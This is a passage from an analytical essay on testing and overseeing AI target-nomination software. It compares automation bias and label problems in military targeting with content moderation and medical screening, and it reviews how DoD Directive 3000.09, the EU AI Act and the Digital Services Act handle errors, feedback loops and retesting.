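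Even the definition of an error can depend on what a commander intended. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which governs American weapons with autonomous functions, requires officials to minimise "unintended engagements". It defines these as the use of force against people or objects "that commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets", including unacceptable collateral damage.

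In 2015, a coalition strike near Mosul destroyed two family homes. The coalition intended to hit those buildings but was wrong about what they were. Read literally, the term "unintended engagement" does not cover that error, although the department might count the family's deaths as unacceptable collateral damage. If software had nominated the homes and a person had approved them, a test that counted only unintended engagements could have recorded the strike as a success.

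A military that wanted comparable labels over time would have to record the facts separately from the legal conclusion. For example, investigators could note that a building contained a family of four and no weapons, and lawyers could decide whether the strike was permissible. If the rules changed, the military could derive new labels from the recorded facts. Pinterest has to relabel its gold sets when its policy changes because its labels record only the policy decision.

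### Doctrine, lawyers and test ranges

The argument against applying civilian findings to targeting is that military reviewers do not work like moderators. They follow doctrine, and a legal adviser can object before a strike. They can compare imagery with intercepted calls, informants' reports and other intelligence, while a screening radiologist has little more than the X-rays. Armed forces can also stage exercises in which they know the identity of every vehicle. If all this is true, experiments on crowdworkers and lone radiologists overstate the danger.

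Doctrine can help, but it can also make automation bias official, as it did when the US Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Doctrine for the newest systems may not exist yet. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, examines how the United States, Britain, NATO and Israel have approached AI targeting, and ends with five sets of draft procedures for units. It offers them as a stopgap because the army has yet to publish any through its formal process. Content moderators also have detailed rules, but few of Snapchat's moderators read them regularly.

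A legal adviser, unlike an image analyst, checks whether an attack would be lawful given the facts in the file, such as the value of the target and the number of civilians nearby. If the file describes a family home as a weapons store, the adviser may apply the law correctly and still approve the strike. Legal review therefore protects well against misapplied rules but much less well against a wrong label.

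The best answer to automation bias is several independent sources of intelligence. Suppose an analyst, a lawyer and a commander would each let through 30% of wrong nominations. If their mistakes were unrelated, fewer than 3% of wrong nominations would get past all three. If all three relied on the same video, up to 30% could. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues wrongly treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own. An analyst could make the same mistake on a larger scale if the software nominated a house because of a phone signal and a second database listed the house as suspicious because of the same phone. A useful file would record the original source of each piece of evidence, so that a reviewer could count the independent sources.

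Targeting classifiers can have trustworthy labels from exercises and test ranges, where the organisers know which vehicles are decoys and which are ambulances. The organisers can include objects that the software would ignore, which lets them measure sensitivity as well as precision. They can also repeat the exercise with the software switched off to check whether operators have lost skill. Neither moderation nor screening can create realistic new cases on that scale.

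But exercise labels are a gold set, because the organisers choose the cases instead of drawing them at random from a war. These labels are good for comparing versions of the software, but they can't show how often it will be wrong in a city the organisers did not imagine. No weighting can correct for objects the exercise left out (the positivity problem again). People may also behave differently when they know nothing is at stake.

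Sample size also limits what an exercise can show. If the software made 300 nominations in an exercise without a mistake, the organisers could be 95% confident that its error rate under those conditions was below 1%. At an error rate of 1%, a campaign with 10,000 nominations would include about 100 mistakes.

Exercises are also better at producing labels for equipment than for people. A soldier who plays a shopkeeper behaves the way the exercise's designer thinks shopkeepers behave. If the designer shares the analysts' assumptions, the label will be correct within the exercise, but the test will miss the errors those assumptions cause. A military could reduce this problem by having people from the region design the civilian part of the exercise and by adding stored footage of past mistakes for which the truth is now known.

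The objections are therefore reasons to expect smaller effects in targeting than civilian research would predict, perhaps much smaller for a carefully planned strike. Checking for these effects is still necessary, because each safeguard works only under conditions that an outsider can't currently verify.

### What the law requires after a change

European law treats the three fields very differently. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *High-risk AI systems*, explicitly addresses feedback loops. If a high-risk system keeps learning after it goes on sale, its developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any loop that arises.

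Read literally, the rule covers only systems that keep learning in use. A mammography model that stays fixed until its developer releases a new version may fall outside it, even if the developer trains that version on examinations the old one had sorted. The same feedback loop still occurs, but more slowly. Content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The rule will not apply for some time either. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, amendments adopted in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* names medical devices among such products, so the later date presumably applies to mammography software. The amending regulation, the European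 Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that the duties were postponed because technical standards and the national bodies for checking compliance were late.

Article 15 might never fully apply to medical software. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes a new provision that lets the European Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 for a product if other EU law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies. Medical device law requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, but the Commission will have to decide whether that provides equivalent protection against feedback loops.

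The same text keeps the Act's exclusion for AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sold the same classifier to an army and to a civilian agency could not use the army contract to exempt the civilian version. But an army that retrained its copy on its own analysts' approvals would have no duty under the Act to look for a feedback loop.

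In content moderation, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024. It requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints, and platforms may not make these decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". A dissatisfied user can then go to an independent dispute body. The law guarantees some human labels however much a platform automates, but only for cases that users contest. A reviewer who hurriedly confirmed the machine's recommendation might also satisfy the wording.

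The American directive on weapons covers testing after a change in more detail than either European law. After a system's first operational tests, its developers must test any later change to make sure that "critical safety features have not been degraded", and the Pentagon's operational test office directs what data they collect. Lawyers must review modifications as well as new weapons. If a new version of an autonomous weapon differs substantially in its algorithms, its intended targets or the countermeasures it is likely to meet, senior officials must approve the new version before development and again before it enters service.

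These requirements would catch some of the failures that civilian research describes. To address data drift, the directive requires tests against enemies who adapt and a way to notice when changed conditions call for more testing. It does not specify how many labelled cases a test needs, or require that the people who label them work without seeing the software's answers. The U.S. Department of Defense also requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Fast reprogramming helps when the enemy changes its camouflage, but the labels engineers can get fastest are the ones analysts produced while seeing the software's answers.

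NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. The directive does lack detailed protocols, but it requires "rigorous" tests of any AI in a weapon.

A larger gap is that the directive applies only to weapon systems. Software that sorts surveillance data and suggests targets to military staff may not count as one, even if its suggestions lead to a strike an hour later. If such software is part of a weapon and a person selects each target, the weapon is "semi-autonomous" and needs testing but not the senior review. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software connecting sensors to weapons should itself count as a weapon system. Under that definition, engineers who retrained a model that suggests targets would at least have to consider whether the change required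 new tests.

Outsiders have few ways to check whether anyone follows these rules. A Pentagon spokesperson told a reporter in 2023 that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* covers notifying Congress of these waivers. Such notice is a much weaker check than a European user's power to make a platform re-examine a particular decision.

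The directive is also a policy that the executive can rewrite. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then to review it every year. The Senate committee's draft would write the existing review process into law. According to Liang, it would also require the military to keep records of how its systems select targets and to create a repository of failures and near misses. The repository's labels would be selective, because someone has to notice a near miss before reporting it. But together with the targeting records, it would give auditors a list of cases to sample at random. The draft relies on the operational test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.
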